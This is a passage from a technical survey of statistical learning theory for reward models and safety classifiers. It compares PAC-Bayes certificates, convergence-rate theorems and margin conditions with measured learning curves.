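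The estimate based on the training-loss curve looks more promising because it doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. If a reward model sees 100,000 comparisons once, and its loss on new comparisons during training averages 0.05 nats above its final loss, the estimated information is 5,000 nats, or 7,200 bits, for a network of any size. With this estimate, the simple bound would give a gap of at most 16 points.

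That figure would not be a valid certificate. The method subtracts a code length that is an upper limit on the information left in the data, so the difference may understate the information in the model. The receiver would also need the response pairs to rebuild the model, so the guarantee would again cover only new labels on the same pairs.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues have the closest existing results to a bound for reward models. They started from five published models that classify text as safe or unsafe: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They adapted each model to four benchmarks and computed a certificate, an upper bound on the error with 95% confidence, from the same examples they trained on.

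Their LoRA-GT adapter trains as little as one number per layer. It changes a weight matrix W₀ by adding

U S (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ,

where U, S and V come from a singular value decomposition of W₀, and a stored seed regenerates the random matrices P. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the weight matrices in a layer share.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers. With one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, the adapter's weights take up 64 bits. An earlier version also stored a 16-bit scale for each layer to convert the rounded values back, which added 512 bits for a total of 576. LoRA-GT uses one 16-bit scale for the whole network, so the total is 80 bits.

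Rounding to 2 bits turns each number into zero, the scale, or minus the scale. In tests of 60 adapters, it raised the training error by 12.5 points on average when the scale was just large enough to cover the largest number. Searching for a better scale cut the increase to 6.5 points.

The certificate uses a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound:

kl(R̂‖R) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n,

where kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). On average, it is about 1.5 points tighter than the square-root version. The table gives the ranges over the five judges. LoRA's certificate was 100% in every case.

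| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates exceed the test error by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. On Egida, a set of attempts to make language models produce harmful responses, the gap is 19 to 24 points, but the certificates are still better than guessing.

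Lamb and colleagues also certified the judges' probabilities using the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The certificates for LoRA-GT were between 13% and 34%. A developer who blocks responses above some probability of harm needs such a guarantee as well as one on the error rate.

### The cost of a certifiable adapter

LoRA-GT, the smallest of the three adapters, has the best certificates, but LoRA had the lowest test error for all 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. LoRA-GT was also less accurate than LoRA-XS, the intermediate adapter, in 17 of the 20. A developer who chose among the three by certificate would therefore usually have picked the least accurate. Compared with LoRA, that choice would have lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points in most cases and by 16 points for the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis.

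When data are plentiful, this loss of accuracy is another reason to prefer a held-out set. On BeaverTails, a developer could hold out 5,000 examples and train with LoRA on the remaining 98%. If the error stays near 14%, the held-out guarantee is about 16%, which is lower than any of the LoRA-GT certificates and applies to a more accurate judge.

With little data, the choice is harder. In one experiment, Lamb and colleagues selected LoRA-GT settings for the smaller Llama Guard either by certificate or by error on a held-out tenth of the training data. On Egida, selecting by certificate gave a certificate of 39%, while selecting by held-out error gave one of 57%. The model selected by certificate had a higher test error, 20.4% against 16.8%, but the difference is only about 7 of 196 test examples. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the two methods gave almost the same test error.

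Certificates depended much more on the adapter than on the size of the base model. Across five adapter types, shorter descriptions gave tighter certificates in 39 of 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. This is partly by construction, because the formula includes the description length. The weak effect of base size is more informative. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates for Qwen3Guard were 17.4%, 17.4% and 16.9% at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with test errors of 16.8%, 16.5% and 16.2%. Norm-based bounds would have grown substantially over this range.

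### From a yes-or-no judge to a reward model

The mathematics of these certificates needs little change for a reward model. Pairwise error is 0 or 1, like a judge's error, so n is the number of comparisons. The Brier score also works, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability. Lamb and colleagues define the correct label as a fixed function of the prompt and response, but the bound also holds when annotators disagree.

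Disagreement makes the bound less effective because the sharper form helps most when errors are rare. If the sample size and description length are such that the simple bound allows a gap of 10 points, the sharper bound allows about 8 points at a training error of 15%, but 9.6 points at 30%, which is more typical for human preferences.

A larger obstacle is that an ordinary language model has no output for a reward. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard could already judge safety, so a change of 80 bits was enough to adapt them. To produce a reward, developers add a linear layer, which has 4,096 weights in a network with an internal width of 4,096. At 2 bits each, these weights take up 8,192 bits and raise the permitted gap to 17 points with 100,000 comparisons, even if the rest of the network is unchanged. A developer could avoid this by starting from an existing reward model, or by reading the preference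 from the probability that the language model assigns to an answer such as "A".

Clustering by prompt loosens the bound further. If 100,000 comparisons come from 10,000 prompts, an analyst can treat each prompt as one independent example, which makes the permitted gap about three times as large. This problem doesn't arise in a safety dataset with one response per prompt.

Lamb and colleagues note that changing the generator, its system prompt or the mix of prompts requires a new calculation on newly labeled data. Training a language model against the reward changes the generator, so it also requires a new calculation.

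### A PAC-Bayes theorem for preference comparisons

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, state a PAC-Bayes bound directly for reward models. Their model first infers two sets of hidden variables: weights for objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and semantic features of each response. It then computes the reward from both. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives

R ≤ R̂ + √( (D + log(1/δ) + 2.5 log n + 8) / (2n − 1) ),

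where D adds up the KL divergences between the inferred hidden variables and their priors over all n training comparisons.

Because D is a sum over comparisons, it normally grows in proportion to n. If the divergence averages k nats per comparison, the permitted gap approaches √(k/2) instead of zero as n grows. Keeping the gap within 10 points requires k to be at most 0.02 nats. Shifting the mean of one semantic feature by 0.2 standard deviations for one of the two responses would be enough to reach that limit. Liu and colleagues write that a large enough sample makes the penalty small, but this is true only if the hidden variables carry almost no information about each comparison.

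The theorem also leaves out the complexity of the networks that infer the hidden variables and compute the reward. Training fits their weights, but D has no term for those weights. In the compression bounds above, complexity comes mainly from describing what training changed.

The main experiments report accuracy instead of values of the bound, so they support the method but don't test the theorem. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, the new model scored 92.4% and an ordinary reward model 89.0%.

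### Bounds for unmodified networks

A bound that applied to the original network would avoid the loss of accuracy from compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes one that divides the input space into regions and counts the training examples in each. It reports non-vacuous values for 30 image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%.

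The theorem as stated can't be correct for every trained model. The theorem's computable version depends on the model only through the model's training error and the range of the loss. A lookup table that stores the correct answers for the training images and gives a wrong answer for every other image would have zero training error. It would therefore receive a bound at least as low as the real network's, but its error on new images would be close to 100%. The problem appears to come from a proof step that fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples as independent of it.

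The lookup table also shows why compression bounds include a description length. Storing 100,000 arbitrary labels takes about 100,000 bits, so with 100,000 comparisons the bound permits a gap of 59 points. This makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for arbitrary labels.

### Certifying an accuracy and predicting its changes

These certificates depend on a model's training error and compressed size, so a developer can compute them only after training the model. A developer therefore can't use a certificate based on 10,000 comparisons to predict how accurate the model would be with 100,000. For an 80-bit adapter, going from 100,000 to 400,000 comparisons would lower the gap allowed by the simple bound from 1.8 to 0.9 points, even if the accuracy of such a small adapter had stopped improving.

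The best description length also changes with the amount of data. Lamb and colleagues found that rounding LoRA-GT to 2 bits gave better average certificates on the two small benchmarks, while 4 bits was better on the two large ones. One can therefore use the bound to choose how much detail to keep for a given n. The bound doesn't predict how much the extra detail will reduce training error. The four benchmarks also differ too much in content to show a learning curve.

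The effect of model size varies from study to study.

| Models | Parameters | Amount of data | Bound, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with SubLoRA, counting documents | 124 million to 849 million | Fixed | 96.4% to 96.5% error |
| LLaMA2, counting tokens | 7 billion to 70 billion | Fixed | 47.5% to 58.3% error |
| Pythia, counting tokens | 70 million to under 12 billion | Grows with model size | Loss bound falls |
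| Qwen3Guard with LoRA-GT on BeaverTails | 0.6 billion to 8 billion | Fixed | 17.4% to 16.9% error |

In the GPT-2 experiments, every larger model had a slightly lower bound on log-loss than the smallest model, but the bound on error showed no clear trend with size. Pairwise accuracy measures error, so the second result is more relevant to reward models.

Only the Pythia study extrapolates its bound to larger models, using scaling curves fitted to measurements. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a training curve can show that a model contains little information, but not why. Their method would take a reward model's measured learning curve as an input. It could turn a curve like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments into a bound, but it couldn't explain why learning in those experiments began at about 2,000 comparisons.

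## Convergence-rate theorems for preference data compared with measured learning curves

A convergence-rate theorem describes how fast a reward model's error falls as the number of comparisons n grows. Most such theorems have the form

excess error ≤ C · n^(−a).

The theorem specifies the exponent a but not the constant C. If a = 0.1, for example, quadrupling the number of comparisons lowers the bound by 13%, whereas a 1/√n rate would halve it.

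Unlike a compression bound, a rate doesn't give a number for the error, but it predicts the shape of the learning curve before anyone collects a label, so researchers can compare it with a sweep over dataset sizes. A single accuracy figure can't contradict a rate, because a larger constant C would always accommodate the figure. The rate is an upper limit on the error for the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, so the measured error may well fall faster than n^(−a). If the error keeps falling more slowly than n^(−a) as the dataset grows, an assumption is wrong.

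### Linear rewards on fixed features

The simplest theorem treats the pretrained network as fixed and trains only the last layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the network's internal state at the final token, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let E be the root-mean-square error of the predicted score differences over the training pairs. Apart from a small regularization term, with probability at least 1 − δ,

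E ≤ C · (2 + e^s + e^(−s)) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where s is the largest score difference that the model allows. The squared error therefore falls as d/n. So does the excess log-loss, because the log-loss is nearly quadratic close to its minimum.

This would be useless as a numerical bound. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.2, but when s = 5 the factor in front of it is 150, so the bound allows an error of 30 points times C.

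The usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression avoids the worst-case factor and gives an excess log-loss of d/(2n), where d is the number of feature dimensions and n is the number of comparisons. With d = 4,096, that is 0.02 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 0.2 nats for 10,000. When annotators agree 73% of the time, the lowest possible loss is only 0.25 to 0.32 nats below the loss from guessing, so a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons should have learned very little. Real reward models do much better. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, reducing the training data from 64,000 comparisons to 8,000 lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. If the linear theory applies to such models at all, far fewer than 4,096 directions in feature space can matter.

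Zhu and colleagues also analyze the InstructGPT practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. The convergence rate is the same, but n is the number of rankings, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses don't count as 36 independent comparisons. Fitting each ranking as a whole gives less variable estimates in large samples.

### The coverage condition

The linear theorem bounds the error only on score differences like those in the training pairs. Suppose response length is a feature and both responses in every training pair have the same length. The weight on length can then take any value without changing the training loss. Held-out pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem, but a policy optimized for high scores might produce extremely long responses.

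Theorems about policies chosen using a learned reward need a coverage condition, which requires the training comparisons to be informative about the responses the policy would choose. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however large the number of comparisons, n, is. On the same problem, a pessimistic rule, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, loses only about 1/√n. For problems with a given level of coverage, they prove that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(d/n), where d is the number of features in the reward model.

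Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the pessimistic approach to any class of reward functions that contains the true one. They replace d with the logarithm of a bracketing number. A bracket is a lower and an upper function that differ by at most ε on every pair of responses, and it contains a reward model if the model's predicted preference probabilities always lie between the two. The bracketing number B(ε) is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the entire class. With high probability, the pessimistic policy loses at most

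C · κ · √( log(B(1/n)/δ) / n )

times a coverage coefficient, compared with any target policy. The factor κ grows with the range of the rewards, much like the exponential factor in the linear theorem.

For linear rewards, log B(1/n) is about d log n, which recovers the earlier rate. For a network with P free parameters, it is typically about P log n, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model would need more than 7 billion comparisons for the theorem to give a useful bound.

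The coverage coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. If the target policy makes each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely than the data-generating model does, the ratio for the full response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and in the worst case the required n grows by the same factor. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step isn't enough when annotators compare complete responses. With only per-step coverage, the loss in some problems doesn't shrink as n grows.

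A newer paper, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), proves that for linear rewards and n training prompts, the policy's shortfall falls as 1/√n, up to logarithms. The bound has no explicit factor of d, but its constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of a feature matrix, so dimension may still matter indirectly. The proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. It assumes that the training procedure has access to the true reward of every response. With enough varied prompts, the procedure then recovers the true weights exactly, which would be impossible with noisy preference labels. The theorem covers the step after reward modeling, so it does not predict a reward model's learning curve.

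### Smooth rewards in 4,096 dimensions

Linear theorems assume away the approximation gap. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs. A smoothness of β = 2, for example, limits its first and second derivatives. For a deep network of suitable width and depth, the mean squared error of the learned reward is at most

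A · d^(⌊β⌋+1) · (log n)² · n^(−β/(d+2β)),

plus a term of order 1/√n. Here ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down, and A collects the remaining constants.

This theorem has its own coverage condition. It treats responses as a fixed set of options, the same for every prompt, and comparisons as links between them. The condition requires a certain eigenvalue of this network to stay above some positive limit, and the bound is inversely proportional to that limit. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the eigenvalue is 2 for two options and 0.002 for 1,000. It is zero when some options have no chain of comparisons connecting them. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the condition fails if every response counts as a separate option.

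Dimension causes an even larger problem. With d = 4,096 and β = 2, the exponent is 2/4,100, or about 0.0005. Doubling the data reduces the power-law factor by only 0.03%, and halving that factor would take about 10⁶¹⁷ times as many comparisons. The (log n)² factor grows by 12% between 100,000 and 200,000 comparisons, so the bound, taken literally, gets worse with more data until n reaches about 10¹⁷⁸⁰.

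The exponent is so small because the assumptions allow very complicated rewards. To learn a generic smooth function, a model needs examples near every part of the input space, and halving the distance between examples takes 2^d times as many. Smoother rewards are easier to learn, but an exponent of 0.25 would require β = 2,048, and the factor in front would then be 4,096 to the power 2,049.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, apply similar theory to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They contrast reward modeling with chatbot leaderboards, where 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models. Estimating a separate score for each of m items takes at least about m log m random comparisons, but a preference dataset usually has only m/2 comparisons for m responses. A reward model therefore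 has to use embeddings to share information between responses.

Their theorem assumes that the reward is a smooth function of a known d-dimensional embedding, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities then falls as

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

up to logarithms, where α describes the regularity of the true probabilities. With α = 1, β = 2 and d = 4,096, doubling the data helps by 0.07%.

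Sun and colleagues also derive a recommendation to label pairs of responses that are similar in quality. Converting an error in probability into an error in reward involves dividing by p(1 − p), where p is close to the probability that the first response wins. This multiplies the error by 4 for an evenly matched pair and by about 100 when p = 0.99. However, evenly matched pairs also have the noisiest labels, so high agreement is harder to reach for a developer who follows the recommendation.

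### Intrinsic dimension

A 4,096-number embedding may vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. If the data lie close to a lower-dimensional curved surface, the dimension of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension, could replace d in the exponent of the convergence rate.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) uses this idea to explain how loss depends on model size. A network with P parameters can divide a d-dimensional surface into about P regions, each with a width proportional to P^(−1/d). If the network is linear within each region, its error is proportional to the width squared. Squaring the error gives a loss that falls as P^(−4/d). The theory predicts an exponent of at least 4/d, and exactly 4/d for functions with no special structure.

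Inferring the dimension from the scaling curve would make such a theory circular, so Sharma and Kaplan measured it separately. For each data point, they compared the distances to its two nearest neighbors in the network's final layer. The second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of points on a two-dimensional surface, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. In experiments with artificial data, the measured dimension closely matched 4 divided by the scaling exponent. For GPT-type language models, the exponent implied a dimension of 53, while the direct measurement was at least 90. These values satisfy the inequality but are far from equal.

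Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, prove that a transformer's squared error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms, where n is the number of training samples and the target function has smoothness β of at most 1 on a d-dimensional surface. They trained language models with 125 million parameters on three datasets and, taking β = 1, predicted the data exponents to within 0.02. This is much closer than the 4,096-dimensional theorems could get, but an error of 0.02 is sizable for exponents this small. At d = 20 the predicted exponent is 0.09, and exponents within 0.02 of that correspond to dimensions from 16 to 26.

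Neither study trained reward models. Havrilla and Liao's theorem also assumes that each training example reveals the target's exact value, whereas a preference label is a noisy comparison of two unknown values.

### The exponent that reward models show

The summarization study gives a rough exponent for human preferences, but it depends on the accuracy ceiling, which labelers' 72% agreement rate puts between 72% and 83%. The trend of 1.1 points per doubling implies that a reward model with 70% accuracy at 64,000 comparisons would have had 66.7% at 8,000. On those figures, the excess error fell from 5.3 to 2 points if the ceiling is 72%, for an exponent of 0.47, and from 16.3 to 13 points if it is 83%, for an exponent of 0.11.

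The next table shows the dimension at which each theorem's exponent would equal the measured one.

| Exponent | Luo and colleagues, β = 2 | Havrilla and Liao, β = 1 | Sun and colleagues, β = 2, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 14 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.47 | below 1 | 2 | 5 |

Only Havrilla and Liao's theorem allows d to be an intrinsic dimension. The table is also generous in treating all exponents as comparable. The theorems bound squared error or a divergence between probabilities, and without further assumptions only half of the exponent carries over to pairwise error. Guaranteeing a pairwise exponent of 0.11 would require the three dimensions to be about 5, 7 and 14. These are well below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured for language models, though a reward model might ignore most of what a language model needs to predict text.

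At the other extreme, the linear theorem gives an exponent of 1 for squared error, which guarantees an exponent of 0.5 for pairwise error. That is close to the measured value if the ceiling is 72%. If the ceiling is 83%, reward models learned much more slowly than the theorem predicts, and at least one of its assumptions would have to be wrong for them. A more precise estimate of the ceiling would therefore help distinguish these theories more than another sweep over the same range.

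A small exponent would also explain why accuracy gains looked constant. With an exponent of 0.11, the three doublings add 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 points. These gains are closer to the published trend than those under a 1/√n rate, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

The same uncertainty affects dimensions estimated from model size. Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives a dimension of 94 for POLAR's fitted exponent of 0.0425. A fit with a loss floor of 0.30 nats is almost as good, but its exponent is 0.18, which gives a dimension of 23.

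### The threshold at small n

A power law drops fastest at the beginning. Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite: held-out loss stayed close to chance up to about 2,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues' theorem holds only for "sufficiently large n", so it is consistent with a threshold but doesn't specify where it is.

Theorems that assume clusters do contain thresholds. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. They assume k concepts, such as risk aversion, each with one cluster of embeddings for statements that fit the concept and another for statements that don't. With q training examples per cluster, the error on new examples is at most

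2kq² · e^(−q^(1/4)/6).

This eventually falls faster than any power of q, but even with one concept it stays worse than chance until q reaches about 6 billion. A tighter version in the paper's appendix is harder to interpret. The theorem also needs at least d/5 examples per cluster, or 820 for a 4,096-dimensional embedding, while the dataset in the experiments has 500. The experiments support a weaker prediction, that reward differences grow more slowly when a model trains on more concepts at once. Im and Li observed this with 1 to 16 concepts, on both training examples and new ones.

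Their follow-up allows for mislabeled pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, place the embeddings on a sphere, concentrated around one direction for each answer. Once n is large enough, the error against the correct labels drops to a very small value that no longer depends on n. Ignoring logarithms, the required n is proportional to

((2 + g)/g)² / (1 − 2ε)²,

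where g measures how concentrated the embeddings are and ε is the share of wrong labels. Raising ε from 10% to 27% triples the required number of comparisons. Lowering g from 2 to 1/8, the range in their simulations, raises it about 70-fold.

This is the closest that these theorems come to Gao and colleagues' threshold, but the predicted curve after the threshold has the wrong shape. Gao and colleagues' losses fell gradually above 2,000 comparisons, even though their artificial labels contained no noise. Model size should also affect the threshold, with wider networks raising it in the linear theory because they have more features, and larger models lowering it in the cluster theory because they tend to separate the clusters better. Gao and colleagues found no substantial change in either direction.

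### Larger networks on the same data

Luo and colleagues split the excess risk into an approximation error, which falls as the network grows, and a stochastic error, which rises because a larger network can fit more noise. They warn that once a network can represent the true reward, making it wider or deeper does not help.

They tested this trade-off in a simulation with ten-dimensional inputs and two possible responses. The true reward of one response was a sine function of a weighted sum of transformed inputs, and the other response had the opposite reward. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times. The networks had between 64 and about 20 million parameters.

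The reward lost by following the learned scores fell as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose for the largest ones. Many configurations in between did almost equally well, so a developer wouldn't need to know the reward's smoothness to choose a reasonable size. The experiment supports the trade-off but doesn't test the exponent, because the amount of data stayed fixed. The simulated reward was also easier to learn than the theorem's worst case, because it depended on the ten inputs only through a single weighted sum.

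Reward models built from language models don't show this decline in the same way. In the summarization study, accuracy kept rising with model size up to 13 billion parameters. With 64,000 comparisons, the largest model had about 200,000 parameters per comparison, while the largest simulated networks had about 1,200. Larger models were sometimes less accurate in *WorldPM*, but on test sets from different sources than the training data, so poor transfer could be the cause.

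The theorem's recommendation wouldn't help a developer choose a network size. For d = 4,096, β = 2 and 100,000 comparisons, its formulas give about 70 trillion units per layer and 700,000 layers, which is much larger than any existing reward model. The warning about oversized networks is sensible for networks that start from random weights, but the formulas don't give the size at which a pretrained network becomes too large.

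### Pretraining as an assumption

The theorems of Zhu et al. and Sun et al. account for pretraining only by assuming that good features already exist, and the theorem of Luo et al. does not include pretraining. None of the three predicts how much better a larger model's features will be, or how many fewer labels that model will need as a result.

The simplest way to include pretraining in a rate is to assume that it lowers the constant C and leaves the exponent unchanged. Its benefit in percentage points would then shrink as n^(−a). As a rough check, *WorldPM* reports results for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on forum data and then fine-tuned. The forum training added 3.3 points when fine-tuning used 7,000 comparisons and 0.7 points when it used 800,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.33. This curve predicts a gain of 1.4 points at 100,000 comparisons, but the measured gain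 was 2.4. The three fine-tuning datasets come from different sources, so the mismatch could be due to differences in the data rather than an error in the formula.

Im and Li's measure of separation is more promising because a developer can compute it from a few labeled examples before training. They measured the distance between the average embeddings of positive and negative examples for two behaviors.

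| Model | "Desire to remove safety precautions" | "Willingness to make acausal trades" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model tolerated wrong labels best and the smallest model worst, as the theory predicts. But separation was measured as raw distance, and embeddings from different models can differ in overall length, which may account for part of the difference between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. Three models are also too few to show whether separation could explain why forum pre-training helped only the larger models in Anthropic's 500-comparison test.

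## Margin and low-noise conditions and the possibility of fast rates

If nine annotators in ten prefer one response, a handful of labels is enough to identify the preferred response. If only 51 in 100 do, it takes about 10,000 labels to be reasonably sure. The slower convergence rates allow for the worst case, in which almost every pair is that close. Theorists obtain faster rates for reward models by assuming that people's preferences are rarely so evenly split.

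### Two conditions on the labels

Let η again be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair. The Massart condition requires η to differ from ½ by at least a fixed γ on every pair. If γ = 0.2, an annotator prefers one of the two responses with probability at least 0.7 on every pair.

The Tsybakov condition allows close pairs but limits how many there are. For every distance t, the share of pairs with η within t of ½ must be at most

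C · t^(α/(1−α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α = ½, halving the distance halves the permitted share. If α = ¾, it cuts the share to an eighth. At α = 0 the condition allows any number of close pairs.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, η is close to ½ when the two rewards are nearly equal, so the Massart condition rules out small reward differences. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) points out that, for logistic models in general, the condition excludes many natural distributions. For two responses sampled from the same language model, it is more plausible to assume that reward differences vary smoothly around zero. The share of pairs with η within a small distance of ½ is then proportional to that distance, so α = ½.

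### Why clear preferences speed up learning

The best rule always picks the response that more annotators prefer. On a pair where another rule h disagrees with the best rule, h's probability of error is higher by |2η − 1|. The excess error of h is therefore the average of |2η − 1| over all pairs, with pairs on which the rules agree counted as zero.

Let q be the share of pairs on which they disagree. Only these pairs can make the rules' training errors differ, so chance shifts the difference by about √(q/n). Training can mistake h for the best rule only if

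excess error ≤ roughly √(Dq/n),

where D allows for the number of rules in the class.

Without any condition, q can be close to 1, and the excess error can be as large as √(D/n). Under the Massart condition, each disagreement costs at least 2γ, so q is at most the excess error divided by 2γ. Substituting this into the inequality gives

excess error ≤ roughly D / (2γn).

For example, suppose a rule has an excess error of 2 points. With γ = 0.2, it can disagree with the best rule on at most 5% of pairs, and with 100,000 comparisons the chance variation is about 0.07 points. If every pair splits 51 to 49, a rule with the same excess error disagrees with the best rule on every pair, and the variation is 0.32 points.

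For the Tsybakov condition, divide the disagreements into those within t of ½ and the rest. The rest cost more than 2t each, so

q ≤ C · t^(α/(1−α)) + excess error / (2t).

Setting t to the excess error to the power 1 − α makes both terms proportional to the excess error to the power α. Substituting again gives a rate of (D/n)^(1/(2−α)). For fixed D, this scales as n^(−1/2) at α = 0 and n^(−2/3) at α = ½, and approaches 1/n as α approaches 1.

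Hanneke and colleagues proved that this is the best possible rate, closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. In their theorem, D is the VC dimension, the largest number of pairs that the class can label in every possible way. Minimizing the training error comes within a logarithmic factor of the same rate, and *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) notes that this method adapts to the margin automatically, so the developer doesn't need to know α.

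These theorems assume that the class contains the best rule. *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* calls this a strong assumption, and for reward models it fails whenever majority preferences form a cycle.

In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec show that a margin has no effect on the rate if 2γ is below √(D/n). With D = 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, the margin helps only if annotators split at least 55 to 45 on every pair. If D is larger than n, as it would be for an unrestricted network with billions of parameters, no margin is large enough to improve the rate.

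The measured slopes don't suggest a fast rate either. One reward model in the summarization trend improved from 66.7% accuracy at 8,000 comparisons to 70% at 64,000. If its excess error had fallen as n^(−2/3), its accuracy would level off at about 71%, or at about 70.5% under a 1/n rate. Both are below 72%, the lowest ceiling compatible with the labelers' agreement. A fast rate is still possible if the model's size or training method kept it permanently below the ceiling, but then the class would not contain the best rule.

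### A margin around the best response

Luo and colleagues apply a similar condition to reward models, but their theorem bounds regret instead of pairwise error. Regret is the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest learned score. For each prompt, they compare the best response with each alternative, and they require the probability that the best one wins to be close to ½ on few prompts. If Q is the mean squared error of the learned rewards, then

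regret ≤ c · Q^(1/(3−2α)).

The proof sets a threshold τ for the reward lost on a prompt. A nonzero loss of at most τ is possible only if some alternative comes within τ of the best response. The condition limits the share of such prompts, so together they add at most about τ^(1/(1−α)) to the expected loss. A loss above τ requires the errors in the learned rewards to total more than τ, which can happen on at most a share of about Q/τ² of prompts. Luo and colleagues assign each of those prompts the largest possible loss, then choose τ to balance the two contributions.

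The Q/τ² term is larger than necessary, because the loss on a prompt can't exceed the total error in its rewards. Using this limit replaces the term with Q/τ and raises the exponent to 1/(2−α).

| α | Exponent of Q in the published theorem | Exponent with the smaller charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ¾ | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 1 |

The published theorem therefore overstates how much a margin helps. A perfect margin doubles the exponent relative to no margin, rather than tripling it. At α = ½, the value in the paper's worked example, the theorem gives only the exponent that is available without any margin. In that example, the better of two responses wins with a probability spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

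A margin can't compensate for a slow estimate of the rewards. With 4,096 inputs and the smoothness assumed earlier, Q falls roughly as n^(−0.0005), and even with a perfect margin, regret falls only at that rate.

The condition also barely constrains the pairs that annotators usually see, which are two sampled responses. Suppose that a prompt has 100 possible responses, one excellent and 99 equally mediocre. The best response easily beats every alternative, so the condition holds, but 98% of randomly chosen pairs are ties. Even a reward model that always found the excellent response would have an accuracy near 50% on a held-out set of such pairs.

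### Fast rates in log-loss without a margin

Log-loss can fall at a rate of 1/n even if annotators are nearly evenly split on every pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimizing the Bradley–Terry log-loss is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. If some reward function in the class gives the true probabilities, its divergence is zero, so any other function's excess log-loss equals that function's divergence.

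The excess then grows with the square of the error in the reward difference. Let v be the average squared error, and suppose that no reward difference exceeds s in size. The curvature of the log-loss gives

excess log-loss ≥ v / (2(2 + e^s + e^(−s))).

On a single comparison, the two functions' losses differ by at most the error in the reward difference, so the variance of that gap is at most v, and therefore at most a constant times the excess log-loss. This relationship follows from the shape of the loss, whereas the classification argument required a margin. The same substitution then gives a rate of D/n. For s = 5 the constant is about 300, so the guarantee may still be weak at realistic values of n.

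A single pair shows the difference between classification loss and log-loss. If 51% of annotators prefer the first response and a model predicts 49%, the model orders the pair wrongly. This lowers its expected accuracy on that pair by 2 percentage points but adds only 0.0008 nats of excess log-loss.

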